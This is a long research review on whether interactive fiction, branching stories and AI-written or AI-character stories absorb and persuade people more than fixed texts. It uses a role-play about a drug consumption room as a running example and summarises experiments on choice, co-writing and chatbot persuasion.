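The viewpoint experiments suggest that the user may identify with Jo, because the user knows what Jo sees and wants but learns Marta's thoughts mostly from what she says. If so, the user should move towards Jo's opinion and away from that of the others in the room, even if Marta argues well. The students who read about tuition fees were also given the other side's arguments, and still leaned towards the viewpoint character's side.

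Identification can change the user's views only if Jo's opinions come from somewhere other than the user. If an author has described Jo as a worried shopkeeper who fears for the street, the user has a new perspective to adopt. If the user plays themselves, as people do in self-insert stories, Jo holds the user's own views, and identification would change nothing or leave the user slightly surer of what they already thought.

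Playing Jo might still change what users believe about themselves. In the first of two experiments in *Empowering Stories* (Isberner, Richter and colleagues, 2018), 77 people read or watched excerpts from Disney stories with either determined heroines, such as Pocahontas, or passive ones, such as Cinderella. When people were strongly transported, the excerpts affected how much control they felt over their own lives, at least temporarily. The second experiment varied transportation and identification together. Both helped to explain the effect, but the results don't show how much identification contributes on its own. If playing a part works like reading about one, a bold Jo could make the user feel a little bolder without changing their opinion of the consumption room. Making Jo's choices might strengthen this effect.

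Another possibility is that the user identifies with Marta, which is more likely if the model also writes her thoughts and feelings, as role-play allows. The user should then move towards supporting the room. But in the experiments with the lawyer and the doctor, viewpoint no longer had an effect through identification when readers felt very similar to the professional's opponent. A user playing Jo is likely to feel close to Jo, Marta's opponent, which could block the effect in the same way.

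The user may instead remain themselves and come to feel that Marta is a friend. The results on direct address make this plausible. The user should also move towards Marta's view in this case, but because her advice provokes less reactance rather than because they have seen the vote through her eyes. This effect should depend on how much the user likes her, and it might grow over many evenings and spread to other subjects. If Marta mentions next month that she opposes a new car park, a user who feels like her friend might give that some weight, while a user who had only identified with her during the overdose story would have little reason to.

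Finally, the user may alternate between identifying with Jo and with Marta, much as identification with both sisters mattered in the euthanasia experiment. This would probably make opinions more moderate, with firm opponents softening their views but not changing sides. *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* cites research in which identification moderated attitudes even toward the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

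An experimenter could tell some of these possibilities apart by randomly deciding whether Jo is for or against the room, and separately whether Marta is.

| What the user mainly does | Effect of Jo's assigned opinion | Effect of Marta's assigned opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies with Jo | Strong | Weak |
| Identifies with Marta | Weak | Strong, especially if the model writes her thoughts |
| Feels that Marta is a friend | Weak | Weak at first, perhaps stronger with more contact |
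| Moves between Jo and Marta | Moderate | Moderate |

The evidence from passive fiction best fits the view that the user sees events from Jo's point of view and feels that Marta is a friend. If so, the short story may persuade people more than the chat, at least on the first evening. Readers of the story see events from the point of view of Marta, who changes her mind, while users of the chat play Jo and can argue with Marta. A campaigner seeking votes for the consumption room might then do better to rewrite Jo's part than Marta's, for example by making Jo a nurse who has seen too many overdoses.

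## Making choices in a story: experiments before generative AI

A user who plays Jo decides what Jo says and does, unlike a reader of the short story. Researchers studied this difference long before language models could write dialogue, mostly with branching stories. Their experiments test the effect of choice without the adaptation that an AI character adds, and offer the most direct evidence on whether interactive fiction absorbs and persuades people more than passive fiction.

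### Two parts of agency

Agency is the user's power to make choices that visibly change the story. *How to help your depressed friend?* (Scholl, Pandrea and van Enschot, 2022) follows Roth and Koenitz in distinguishing autonomy from effectance. Autonomy is the freedom to choose among many options without feeling pushed towards one. Effectance is how much each choice affects the story, either immediately (local effectance) or later (global effectance).

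Suppose a branching version of the story lets the reader choose Marta's actions. Ten choices about what she eats, wears and listens to would give the reader a lot of autonomy but hardly any effectance. A single choice between calling an ambulance and going back to bed would give the reader hardly any autonomy but a lot of effectance. If she calls, the effect is local if the stranger is breathing steadily a paragraph later, and global if he also turns up at the town meeting the following week.

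Effectance requires a lot of writing from a human author. Five two-way choices whose branches never rejoin require 32 different endings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Many authors therefore use a foldback structure, in which branches separate briefly and then meet again. For example, Marta may ignore the noise behind the shop, but a second noise brings her outside anyway. Foldback also suits researchers, who want every participant to receive the same information. Since readers usually see only the branch they chose, they may feel they have a lot of power over the plot when they have almost none.

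### Why choosing might help, and why it might not

In *Interactive narratives*, Green and Jenkins (2014) proposed the framework that many of these experiments draw on. They distinguish interactive stories from traditional ones by the user's greater control and the plot's looser structure.

Control is the more promising of the two for a persuader. Steinemann, Iten and colleagues (2017) reason in *Interactive Narratives Affecting Social Change* that readers who can steer the story towards their own interests should become more engaged with it and identify more with the character. They may also feel responsible for what happens, which readers of passive fiction rarely do. If Marta goes back to bed and the man dies, a reader may be angry with her, but a player who sent her to bed may feel guilty.

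The looser structure could work against this, because a plot that has to accommodate several routes can't prepare each scene as carefully as a plot with only one. Stopping to make decisions might also break the reader's absorption. The evidence on distraction was mixed from the start. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* (Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues, 2022) cites one study in which a game seems to have distracted children from the warning it contained, and another in which a game strengthened people's intention to quit a harmful behaviour more than a brochure did.

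Making choices in a story might also lead to self-persuasion, the tendency to be moved by what one has said or done. In one experiment, students agreed to write an essay arguing that college should offer either a general or a career-focused education. Their opinions shifted towards the side they had been given, although they never wrote the essay.

Psychologists have several explanations for this. Someone preparing to defend a position looks for arguments in its favour and can find ones that suit their own concerns. People may also trust an argument more when they came up with it themselves. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, acting against one's opinion is uncomfortable, and changing the opinion removes the discomfort. Daryl Bem proposed instead that people work out what they think partly by observing their own behaviour, much as they work out what others think.

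A branching story makes limited use of any of this. A player can click "Vote yes" on Marta's behalf without making an argument, and may only be curious about what happens next. Iten's dissertation on choices in games concludes that the effect of these choices on real helping may depend on how players see themselves immediately afterwards. Players learn something about themselves if they think "I helped that man", but not if they think "I picked the top option". Self-persuasion can also favour either side, since an opponent of the consumption room may have Marta vote no and become surer of their view.

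### Choices that barely change the plot

In *Eliciting Behavior From Interactive Narratives*, Dillman Carpentier, Rogers and Barnard (2015) gave people choices that did not affect the course of the story. In their first experiment, 121 young adults read about a school leaver who sets off to become an actor. Half of them made five choices, such as whether to fly to New York or Hollywood and whether to sleep or rehearse on the plane. The others clicked five times to continue. In both versions the character helps a struggling father at the airport and gives money to a homeless busker, and participants could not change this. At the end, participants could leave, or stay a little longer to visit a website where their clicks would make sponsors give to charity.

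Making choices nearly tripled the odds of staying. About half of all participants stayed, so this corresponds to roughly 63 per cent of those who made choices and 37 per cent of the others. The researchers repeated the experiment with 149 people and an ending in which the actor fails, and then with 260 people and a story about a student with a forgotten exam. Each time, making choices raised people's sense of connection with the character by 0.4 to 0.6 SD.

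In the later experiments, people who felt more connected to the character were more likely to stay, and this connection accounted for part of the effect of choice. In the first experiment, connection didn't predict staying. Dillman Carpentier and colleagues suspect that the actor's sudden success was too implausible for readers to connect with the character. They also write that choice had not raised connection in that experiment, but their figures show that it had.

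These results are some of the best for interactive fiction because the groups read matching stories and clicked the same amount. But the connection score combined questions about friendship and identification with questions about control and responsibility. People who had just made five choices would score higher on the last two even if they felt no closer to the character. It is also uncertain whether they were imitating the character's generosity, since making choices may have left them more willing to continue with the session, whatever it involved. A version with a selfish character would help settle this, and Dillman Carpentier and colleagues suggest testing one in which the character does nothing charitable.

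Scholl and colleagues found much less in their first experiment, which used a story in Dutch about Sofie, a young woman with depression. It compared 73 people who made five choices for her with 68 who read a fixed version. The choices had little effect on the plot. If the reader decided not to answer when a friend rang the doorbell, for instance, Sofie hesitated and then opened the door anyway. Those who made choices felt they had more influence, rating it 5.0 out of 7 against 2.9 for the other group. But they did not reliably identify with Sofie more, feel more transported or learn more. Both versions taught people a good deal about depression. On a 12-question test, those who made choices averaged 9.0, readers of the fixed version 9.2, and a further group who had read neither version 6.6.

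The largest and most careful comparison also found no persuasive benefit. Steinemann, Iten and colleagues adapted an article about a single parent who becomes homeless into a story of 23 paragraphs with eight decisions. Even when interactive and fixed stories begin with the same text, players may steer theirs towards more moving scenes, which would distort the comparison. The researchers therefore saved the version each player produced and gave it to another person, called a yoked control, who read it without making any choices.

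The final analysis included 634 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 SD. Each could give any share of a one-dollar reward to a housing charity. Players felt almost half an SD more responsible for the story than readers did, yet both groups gave about 30 per cent of their reward. Players didn't identify more with the parent or find the story more meaningful. The analysis controlled for how engaged people felt with the story. This might hide an increase in identification that came from engagement, but it can't explain why the two groups donated such similar amounts.

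Steinemann, Iten and colleagues point out that the decisions had few consequences. Opening a letter in the evening instead of the morning meant losing a day of packing, and every player ended up safely at a friend's home. Even people who made the choices didn't feel very responsible. But the researchers accept that interactivity may not increase donations, and that earlier studies may have overestimated its effect because they were too small.

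### Choices with more at stake

One of those earlier studies used *Darfur is Dying*, a game in which a refugee child called Poni must fetch water without being caught by a militia. In *Increasing Donating Behavior Through a Game for Change* (2015), Steinemann, Mekler and Opwis tested three interactive and three fixed versions of Poni's story on 234 people. The interactive versions were the game, a text with choices, and the same text with pictures. Interactivity raised donations by 12 per cent on average, but whether the story was a game or a text made no significant difference. People who interacted also found the story more meaningful, which fully accounted for the increase in donations.

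The result suggests that plain text can be enough, which is encouraging for interactive fiction on a small budget. It also casts some doubt on the idea that choices must change the plot. In the text versions, participants chose which way Poni ran, but the researchers kept the story the same as in the fixed text. They also excluded the few people who won the game, so Poni failed for everyone in the analysis. Perhaps participants only needed to feel that each choice could save her. However, the groups were small, from 29 to 52 people, and the study had no yoked controls.

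After their first experiment, Scholl and colleagues rewrote their story to make the choices matter more. The player was now Mark, Sofie's friend, and could use what he had learned about depression to decide how to talk to her. When Sofie joked about suicide, for example, the player could ignore the remark or respond to it. Some choices affected Sofie's immediate reaction, and others affected whether she agreed to seek help.

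This time, the 50 people who made choices scored about 0.4 SD higher on identification and transportation than the 52 who read a fixed version. They also scored 0.44 SD higher on what Scholl and colleagues call transformative learning, a rethinking of one's own values and habits. Identification, but not transportation, explained part of this effect. Players again knew no more facts about depression than readers.

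Scholl and colleagues note that transformative learning resembles persuasion, but they measured it by asking whether the story had made people question how they normally act. Someone can answer yes without changing their mind about anything. The indirect effect through identification was also barely distinguishable from zero, and the researchers tested the fixed version after the interactive one instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other. The contrast with the first experiment is even harder to interpret because, besides strengthening the choices, the researchers changed the language, the viewpoint character and how the story presented its facts, and they addressed the player as "you".

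An experiment by Engelbrecht and colleagues suggests that showing players the consequences of their choices is not enough to make a story persuasive. Their story about a student house party warned of organ failure from heavy drinking and gave players up to four chances to turn down alcohol. Players who declined got home safely and learned what drinking could have done to them, while those who never declined read about their character's death. Other participants read fixed stories matched to what players had chosen. The analysis included 123 of the 178 students.

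Players felt more strongly than readers that their actions mattered, by about half an SD, but they were no more confident that they could limit their drinking and had no stronger intention to do so. The estimated difference in intention was −0.06 on a seven-point scale (95 per cent interval −0.44 to 0.31). Students in both groups were already confident, averaging about 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. The party in the story may also have been poor practice for a real one, since clicking "no" is much easier than refusing a drink from a friend. As in the second experiment by Scholl and colleagues, the players took part first and the readers later.

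### Playing against watching someone else play

All of these experiments compared making choices with having none, not with watching another person choose. There are signs that spectators may be easier to persuade than the people making the choices.

In *Playing below the poverty line*, Roussos and Dovidio (2016) studied *SPENT*, a popular online game designed to create sympathy for the poor. The player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 who must get through a month of bills, illness and car trouble. The researchers randomly assigned 227 people to play it, watch a recording of someone else playing it, or play an unrelated game about natural disasters. The next table shows how much the first two groups differed from the third, adjusted for age, gender, income and politics.

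| Outcome | Playing *SPENT* | Watching *SPENT* |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards poor people | 0.20 SD (not reliable) | 0.42 SD |
| Support for anti-poverty policies | 0.21 SD (not reliable) | 0.44 SD |

The results don't support the idea that playing is more persuasive than watching, even though *SPENT* offers many decisions with harsh consequences. They don't show that watching works better either, because the two groups differed by only about 0.2 SD, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The closest to a reliable difference was in sympathy, where the watchers scored higher.

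A game in which decisions determine the outcome may suggest that poor people could escape poverty by making better decisions. In Roussos and Dovidio's main experiment, playing did not strengthen this belief, although watching weakened it. In a second experiment with 47 students, those who least believed that society rewards merit saw poverty as more controllable and felt less warmly towards poor people after playing *SPENT* than similar students who had played a game about recycling. With so few participants, this is only a hint. Still, a branching story about Marta could have a similar effect. A player who saves the stranger by making good choices might decide that the town needs alert neighbours more than it needs a consumption room.

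Other studies of *SPENT* are more favourable. Steinemann, Mekler and Opwis cite one in which players' attitudes towards homelessness improved more than those of people who read an article about it. *Why are the Poor Poor and Why Does it Matter?* describes changes in players' beliefs about poverty that lasted up to five months. So the game can persuade people, but these results don't isolate the effect of choice. Steinemann, Mekler and Opwis also describe an earlier experiment with *Darfur is Dying*, in which players were more willing to help than people who watched a recording or read the story as text.

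### Immersive media and health games

Research on virtual reality is also relevant because a headset surrounds the viewer with the story's world. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Present, empathetic, and persuaded*, pooled 25 effects from studies that compared the same kinds of stories in more and less immersive media. The more immersive versions produced slightly more empathy and persuasion, and a much stronger sense of presence, the feeling of being in the place shown. The effect on transportation was not significant, but that estimate used only four results and may have missed a real difference.

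A technology can make people feel strongly that they are somewhere else while persuading them only slightly more. However, immersion is separate from agency, since someone in a headset may have no choices at all and a branching text offers choices without any scenery.

In *First-Person Narratives*, Ball (2020) had 173 students play a nature game in virtual reality. Roughly half could grow plants for the animals, and the others could only explore. Players who felt that they could affect the story were more transported, and the more transported players had greener attitudes and intentions. Feeling in control of the technology was not linked to transportation. But these results are based on how much influence players reported, which the experiment did not assign directly. People who loved the game may have been both more absorbed in it and more inclined to think that their actions mattered.

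Health games usually combine a story with choices, points, pictures and practice. *A Meta-analysis of Narrative Game-based Interventions for Promoting Healthy Behaviors* (2020) pooled 22 studies and found that such games improved behaviour, knowledge, enjoyment and players' confidence in their abilities. The effects varied with the type of game and story, the players' age, and whether they played in groups. These averages are for whole games, so they don't isolate the effect of choice. For example, a game that lets players practise a skill may improve that skill even if its story doesn't persuade them.

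### Which choices make a difference

The direct comparisons only partly fit the explanation many researchers give for the mixed results, which is that choices have to matter.

| Comparison | What the choices could change | Response to the story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillman Carpentier and colleagues | Nothing | More connection | More people stayed for charity |
| Scholl and colleagues, first experiment | Minor details | No reliable change | No gain in knowledge |
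| Steinemann, Iten and colleagues | Minor details | More responsibility | No gain in donations |
| Steinemann, Mekler and Opwis | Little in the text versions, but a child's safety seemed at stake | More meaningful | Higher donations |
| Scholl and colleagues, second experiment | Sofie's reactions and the ending | More identification and transportation | More reflection, no gain in knowledge |
| Engelbrecht and colleagues | Whether the character drinks and survives | Actions felt more meaningful | No gain in confidence or intention |
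| Roussos and Dovidio | Money, work and housing | Somewhat less sympathy than watching | No reliable gain, unlike watching |

Choices that did not change the plot had an effect in one set of experiments, while choices about life and death had none in another. Stakes may matter more than power over the plot, since readers can feel that a decision is important without learning what the other option led to. That would fit the results for Poni and Mark, who both face something frightening that the player wants to prevent. But this explanation came after the results, and none of these experiments randomly varied the importance of the choices while keeping the rest of the story the same.

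The experiments also measured different outcomes. Making choices didn't help people learn facts in either experiment that tested it, but it sometimes made them reflect more or act more generously. Those outcomes depend less on memory and more on how people feel about the character. Chance must account for some of the remaining variation, because most groups were too small to measure an effect of 0.2 SD with any precision.

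Experiments with branching stories give only weak support to the claim that interactive fiction absorbs people more than passive fiction. Making choices reliably gives people a sense of influence and can make them feel responsible, but only some experiments find greater absorption, and the results for persuasion are just as mixed. A fair estimate of the average persuasive advantage is between 0 and 0.2 SD. It could be larger when players have to use what the story has taught them to help someone they care about.

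Engelbrecht and colleagues note that the more freedom a story allows, the less its author controls which message people receive and when. Their players saw the line meant to build confidence only if they turned down a drink. A campaigner who lets players decide Marta's vote will have the same problem, because many opponents of the consumption room will make her vote no. If the campaigner fixes her vote instead, players lose the choice most relevant to the issue.

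## AI-written interactive stories compared with fixed texts

A language model can partly solve this problem. An author can fix one event and its consequences, and let the model fit the rest of the story around whatever the user writes. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two large experiments on such a system. The results are probably the best evidence so far that an interactive story can change attitudes more than a fixed text does, although the effect was substantial on only one of the two topics. The user and the model write a story together about the user's own life, but the system has no AI character for the user to talk to.

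### How the As-If Machine works

Before writing, people fill in a form about their lives. In the first experiment, the form covered a health concern and a typical Friday afternoon, among other things. Four agents, each a language model with its own instructions, then use the answers:

1. The Initializer writes the opening of the story, in which the event reaches this particular person.
2. The Predictor works out what the event would do to that person's daily life.
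3. The Storyteller joins the opening and the consequences into a short plot, which the user never sees.
4. The Autocompleter suggests the next few words when the user pauses, with the plot as its guide. The user can press Tab to accept them or just carry on typing.

A version about the drug consumption room might open with a stranger lying unconscious on the user's own route home. The user decides and writes what happens next. If the user writes "I knelt beside him and", the model might suggest "saw that his lips were blue".

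The Autocompleter is designed to let users describe their own feelings. Early testers objected when they typed "I was" and the model finished the sentence with an emotion they didn't have, so the researchers instructed it to suggest only events and physical details. Words such as "worried" and "panic" were then much more typical of participants' text than of the model's. Participants accepted about one in six of the model's 23,496 suggestions.

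### Two topics, two results

Both experiments randomly assigned people to three groups. The co-writers used the As-If Machine, while the readers got a vignette, a short expert-written text on the same issue. The third group used the same software to write about an unrelated topic, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. Comparing the co-writers with this third group removes any effect of simply writing with an AI.

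The first experiment, in April 2026, had 1,007 participants and was about public funding for science. The co-writers spent about six minutes on a story in which they need a specialist and learn that the earliest appointment is 14 months away, because the hospital has lost a government grant for training doctors. The vignette was about a girl whom doctors had cured of cancer with a form of immunotherapy.

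The second experiment, in August, had 894 participants and was about protecting satellites from cyberattacks. The co-writers had seven minutes to describe how such an attack disrupts their day. The vignette, from a NATO workshop, described the everyday consequences of an attack.

Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their attitudes and about psychological closeness, meaning how near and relevant to their own lives the issue felt. The table shows how much higher the co-writers scored than each of the other groups, in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

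| Topic and outcome | Co-writing against the vignette | Co-writing against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) |
| Science funding: attitudes | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
| Satellites: closeness | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Satellites: attitudes | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

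The increases in closeness were large and almost identical across the topics. Most of the change came at the bottom of the scale, where fewer co-writers felt that the issue had very little to do with them. Part of the increase may only confirm that they did the task, because one question asked whether people could clearly imagine how cuts to science funding might affect them personally, and the co-writers had just spent six minutes imagining that.

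Attitudes are the better test of persuasion, and the results differ sharply between the two topics. On science funding, the advantage over the vignette is barely distinguishable from zero, and the advantage over unrelated writing isn't reliable. On satellites, the effect is about twice the average attitude effect that Rahmani and colleagues found for films and broadcasts relative to no message. For example, the co-writers rated the personal importance of satellite security at 83 out of 100 on average, against 72 for the readers and 69 for the third group.

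However, the vignettes were not very persuasive, which made them easier to outperform than a good short story would be. Subtracting one column of the table from the other gives a rough estimate of the vignettes' own effect. On satellites, they improved attitudes by only about 0.1 SD compared with writing about an unrelated topic. On science funding, vignette readers were slightly less supportive than people who had written about a celebrity or strange sounds.

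The vignettes also had different plots. The girl's recovery shows what science can do, but the long wait is a more direct argument against cuts because it shows what happens when a government stops paying for science. The same confound arises when an improvised Marta makes a better case than the printed one. The satellite comparison was fairer, since both texts were about the everyday damage from an attack, and it also had the larger effect.

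### Why opinions on satellites moved more

Ashkinaze and colleagues had predicted that the system would work best on people who knew little about the issue. Someone who has heard years of argument about science funding probably has a settled view, so reading about one more vivid consequence adds little. Most people have no such view about satellites, and one participant wrote, "I haven't really pondered cybersecurity satellites in the past."

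The prediction held in the first experiment. Among people who rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7, co-writing improved attitudes by 0.32 SD compared with the vignette and 0.21 SD compared with unrelated writing. Among everyone else, both effects were practically zero.

But self-reported familiarity can't explain the gap between the two experiments. Participants in both were about equally unfamiliar with their topic, averaging a little under 3 out of 7. The people who knew more about satellites also moved by 0.47 SD relative to the vignette, further than the people who knew least about science funding.

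Ashkinaze and colleagues favour an explanation based on how settled opinions on a topic are, regardless of how much people say they know about it. Several signs suggested that views on science funding were more fixed than views on satellite cybersecurity. In two years of US national news, they found 493 stories that mentioned science funding and 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Among people who had not used the system to write about the topic, left-right political position explained 3.9 per cent of the variation in attitudes to science funding, compared with 0.7 per cent for satellites. In comments on the task, about twice as many participants mentioned an earlier opinion in the first experiment as in the second.

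This is plausible, but the two topics differ in many ways. The researchers found little sign that changes to the software, differences in the sample or answers bunched at the top of the scale could account for the gap. The first vignette was more moving than the second, which could explain about a fifth of the gap in the comparison with the vignettes, but none of the gap in the comparison with unrelated writing.

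The questions about attitudes are harder to rule out. There were only two on science funding. One asked how much American science had benefited people like the participant over the past decade, and an imaginary wait in the future gives little reason to change that answer. The other asked what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States. The average answers were between 17 and 19 per cent, although the real share is below 1 per cent, and individual answers varied so widely that many were presumably guesses. The satellite experiment's seven questions, about importance, spending and willingness to oppose cuts, fit its story much better.

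The story's details may have mattered too. Some co-writers found the 14-month wait shocking, and others didn't believe it. About one in eight complaints in the first experiment came from people who had become so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about science funding. Similarly, a user who writes about a stranger on their walk home might finish the story worried about the walk, with no opinion on whether the town should open a consumption room.

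If opinion is what matters, an AI-written story about the consumption room should have more effect in a town that has never discussed the idea than in one that has argued about it for months. A campaigner would get the most from it before the issue reaches the newspapers.

### Feeling close without feeling in control

To see how the co-written stories changed attitudes, Ashkinaze and colleagues combined the two experiments and ran a mediation analysis of the co-writers and the vignette readers, 1,265 people in all. It estimates four links, in SDs:

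- Co-writing raised closeness by 0.37.
- Each extra SD of closeness went with 0.61 more transportation.
- Each extra SD of closeness went with 0.42 more support for the policy, among people who were equally transported.
- Each extra SD of transportation went with 0.21 more support, among people who felt equally close to the issue.

The effect through each route is the product of the links along it. The effect through closeness alone is 0.37 × 0.42, or about 0.15 SD. The effect through closeness and then transportation is 0.37 × 0.61 × 0.21, or about 0.05 SD. Co-writing raised transportation by only 0.01 beyond what closeness could account for, so the effect through transportation alone is 0.01 × 0.21, or about 0.002 SD.

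Together these routes account for about 0.20 SD, or 59 per cent, of the total effect of roughly 0.34 SD. The order of the links between closeness, transportation and attitudes is an assumption, because participants reported all three in the same questionnaire.

If the analysis is roughly right, these stories persuaded people mainly by showing them that the issue was about their own lives, and absorption in the story played a minor part. Research on ordinary stories has also found a weak link between absorption, or "transportation", and persuasion. The system didn't consistently absorb people more than a vignette did. Co-writers were 0.38 SD more transported than readers in the satellite experiment, but only 0.10 SD more in the science experiment, and the smaller difference is not reliable. Readers of the story about the girl with cancer reported being more emotionally affected than people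 who had just written about their own illness.

In the separate analysis of science funding, co-writing improved attitudes by 0.33 SD through closeness compared with unrelated writing, but the total effect was only 0.10 SD, which leaves −0.23 SD for everything else. Something about those stories may have worked against their message, possibly the implausible wait or people's preoccupation with their own predicament.

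A sense of control over the story mattered little. Co-writers rated who had been in charge, from −3 for the writing assistant to +3 for themselves. These ratings had almost no correlation with their attitudes (0.04) and only a slight one with how close they felt to the issue (0.10). Neither the amount of the model's text they accepted nor their opinion of AI made a difference, and even people with an unfavourable view of AI came to feel closer to the issue. These are comparisons among co-writers, so they don't show what would happen if the system gave people more or less control. Still, they agree with the experiments on branching stories, in which people who made choices often felt more influential without being more persuaded.

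This suggests that, of the four differences between the two versions of Marta's story, personal address matters more than choice. If so, people might not need to interact with the story. *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026) had 31 older adults each read four AI-written health stories, without interacting with them. Some of the stories drew on details of the participants' own lives. Asked to pick one story, 22 participants empathised most with a personalised one and 26 found a personalised one the most relevant, where chance would give about 15 or 16. The study was small and asked people to choose between stories, so it can't show how much their views would change. But it raises the possibility that a model could write a complete story for each voter, to be sent by post, with much the same result. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested their system as a whole, so they can't say how much of the effect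 depends on the writing.

### The same facts as an essay, a chat and a game

A fairer comparison gives every group the same arguments and facts. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, using five arguments and five supporting facts about either recycling or public transport. One group read an essay, another discussed the topic with a chatbot, and the third played a text-based game that a language model wrote as they went along. The software didn't let anyone end a chat or a game until all five facts had come up.

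In the game about transport, the player is Alex, who waits outside the mayor's office with a folder of evidence, six days before the city decides on its transport plan. At each turn, the player picks one of three suggested actions or types another. The player comes across facts during the story. For example, Alex's folder includes the fact that switching to public transport can halve a person's travel emissions, and a volunteer called Maya repeats it while they collect litter. This game is the closest to the story about Marta of all the systems that researchers have compared with a fixed text.

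However, Alavi and colleagues analysed only 43 people, with 14 or 15 in each group, so they could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1 SD. They also measured attitude change by asking participants whether they thought the topic was now less important to them, more important or the same. They asked similar questions about participants' intention to act and their belief that acting would help.

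| Outcome | Essay | Chatbot | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the topic had become more important | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Said they believed more in its effectiveness | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| Said they had a stronger intention to act | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Correct answers after 24 hours, out of 5 | 2.07 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

The only reliable differences are in the first row, where the chatbot did better than both the essay and the game. The counts in that row are 11 people who talked to the chatbot and 4 who read the essay. The game did no better than the essay on any question about attitudes. Its players scored a little higher on the quiz the next day, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

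Players also rated the arguments as less convincing than the other groups did, and seven of them mentioned problems with realism, compared with four people in the chatbot group and none in the essay group. Some thought their choices worked out too smoothly. Facts also lose some of their authority in fiction, since a player can't tell whether a number in Alex's folder is real or part of the plot. The same is true when an AI character quotes statistics, so Marta may be more convincing when she describes the man behind her shop than when she cites research on overdoses.

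The game may also have done poorly because players contributed so little. Over nearly 14 turns, they wrote about 41 words on average, while the game produced around 1,900. They usually picked one of the suggested actions, so the game was close to a branching story. People who talked to the chatbot wrote about 150 words. If putting an argument into one's own words is persuasive, the chat gave them more opportunity to do it. The game also spread its five facts through more than three times as much text as the chatbot did.

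The participants, recruited through university advertisements, were mostly young and often recycled or took the bus already, so their intentions had little room to improve. The results are useful mainly as a warning that a story can interfere with a message that comes across well in plain conversation.

### Chatbots against a well-written text

Larger trials have compared chatbots with fixed text, though neither used a story. They are relevant because they test responsiveness, one of the main advantages of an AI character.

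*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 930 parents who were reluctant to have their children vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes several cancers. Some parents received no message, some read official public health material, and the rest talked to a chatbot that gave either a model's usual long answers or short, conversational ones. Parents who read the material or talked to a chatbot had to spend at least three minutes doing so.

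Compared with no message, the official text raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.52 SD, the chatbot with long answers by 0.44 and the conversational chatbot by 0.30. The difference between the text and the long-answer chatbot could be due to chance, but the conversational chatbot was reliably less effective than the text. After 15 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect, while the effect of the text was still present after 45 days.

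The chatbots could respond to each parent's own worries, and parents found the one with long answers more empathetic than the text. But they considered both chatbots less effective than the text as messages. The conversational chatbot's manner most resembles a fictional character's, but neither chatbot relied on storytelling, the main strength of fiction. Personal stories were the least common of the 23 persuasion strategies that Sehgal and colleagues looked for in the conversations.

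*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reported a similar result on immigration. An experiment with 838 Americans tested whether an AI chatbot, a human or a written list of arguments could move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale. The chatbot and the human persuaders had the same arguments as the list, and the humans could earn a dollar by succeeding. People enjoyed the AI conversation more and felt that it dealt better with their concerns, but the three groups' final distances from the middle did not differ reliably. Readers of the list moved slightly further than the others.

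Each group had around 280 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 SD. It is also unclear how much any of the three methods changed people's views. Walter excluded people who began in the middle, so anyone who answered a little carelessly the second time was likely to look more moderate. Without a group that received no arguments, we can't tell how often that happened. But carelessness should affect all three groups alike, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

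The main evidence on the other side is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which people who discussed a political issue with a model changed their opinion more than people who read a 200-word message by the same model. The advantage was 2.9 percentage points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-4.5, making conversation 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive. Those figures imply that the message shifted opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10.

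The most likely reason for the disagreement is how much material the readers received. The conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* lasted nine minutes on average, while a 200-word text takes about one minute to read. The vaccination text had roughly 600 words, about as many as the chatbots wrote in a typical conversation, and parents had to spend three minutes on it. Sehgal and colleagues point to an otherwise similar trial in which the chatbot outperformed a brochure by about 4 points out of 100. Parents in that trial talked to the chatbot for twelve minutes on average but had to spend only one minute on the brochure.

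Conversation seems to persuade better than a brief message, but little or no better than a thorough one. Chatbots may be persuasive partly because people are willing to take in more from them. Responsiveness by itself has not yet shown a clear benefit in an experiment that gives both groups the same time and the same arguments.

### The effort of talking to an AI character

Reading a story takes much less effort than taking part in it. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, measured the difference in a game in which a new student organises a campus festival. They randomly assigned 130 players to two versions. In one, players typed whatever they liked and a language model wrote the characters' replies. In the other, players chose from a menu and the characters had scripted lines. The seven tasks included making friends, looking for a missing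 key and persuading someone to approve a budget.

The AI characters increased mental load in all seven tasks. Players found it harder to express themselves (0.88 SD) and were less sure how the characters would respond. They felt freer (0.62 SD) but trusted the characters less (0.41 SD) and thought the game was harder to use. They didn't enjoy the game more overall or have a stronger sense that another person was there. This last result casts doubt on the idea that an AI character creates a bond simply by answering freely.

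Getting to know a character, as someone would on a first evening with Marta, brought the most extra load of any task except designing a publicity image. Yet players of the AI version also picked casual chat and making friends as the tasks best suited to free typing. People may accept the effort when conversation is the point of the scene but resent it when they only want to find the key.

The experiment changed two features at once, so Hsu and colleagues can't say whether typing or the AI's replies caused the load. If typing caused most of it, speaking instead might remove much of the load. The game also ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and better models may be more predictable and easier to trust.

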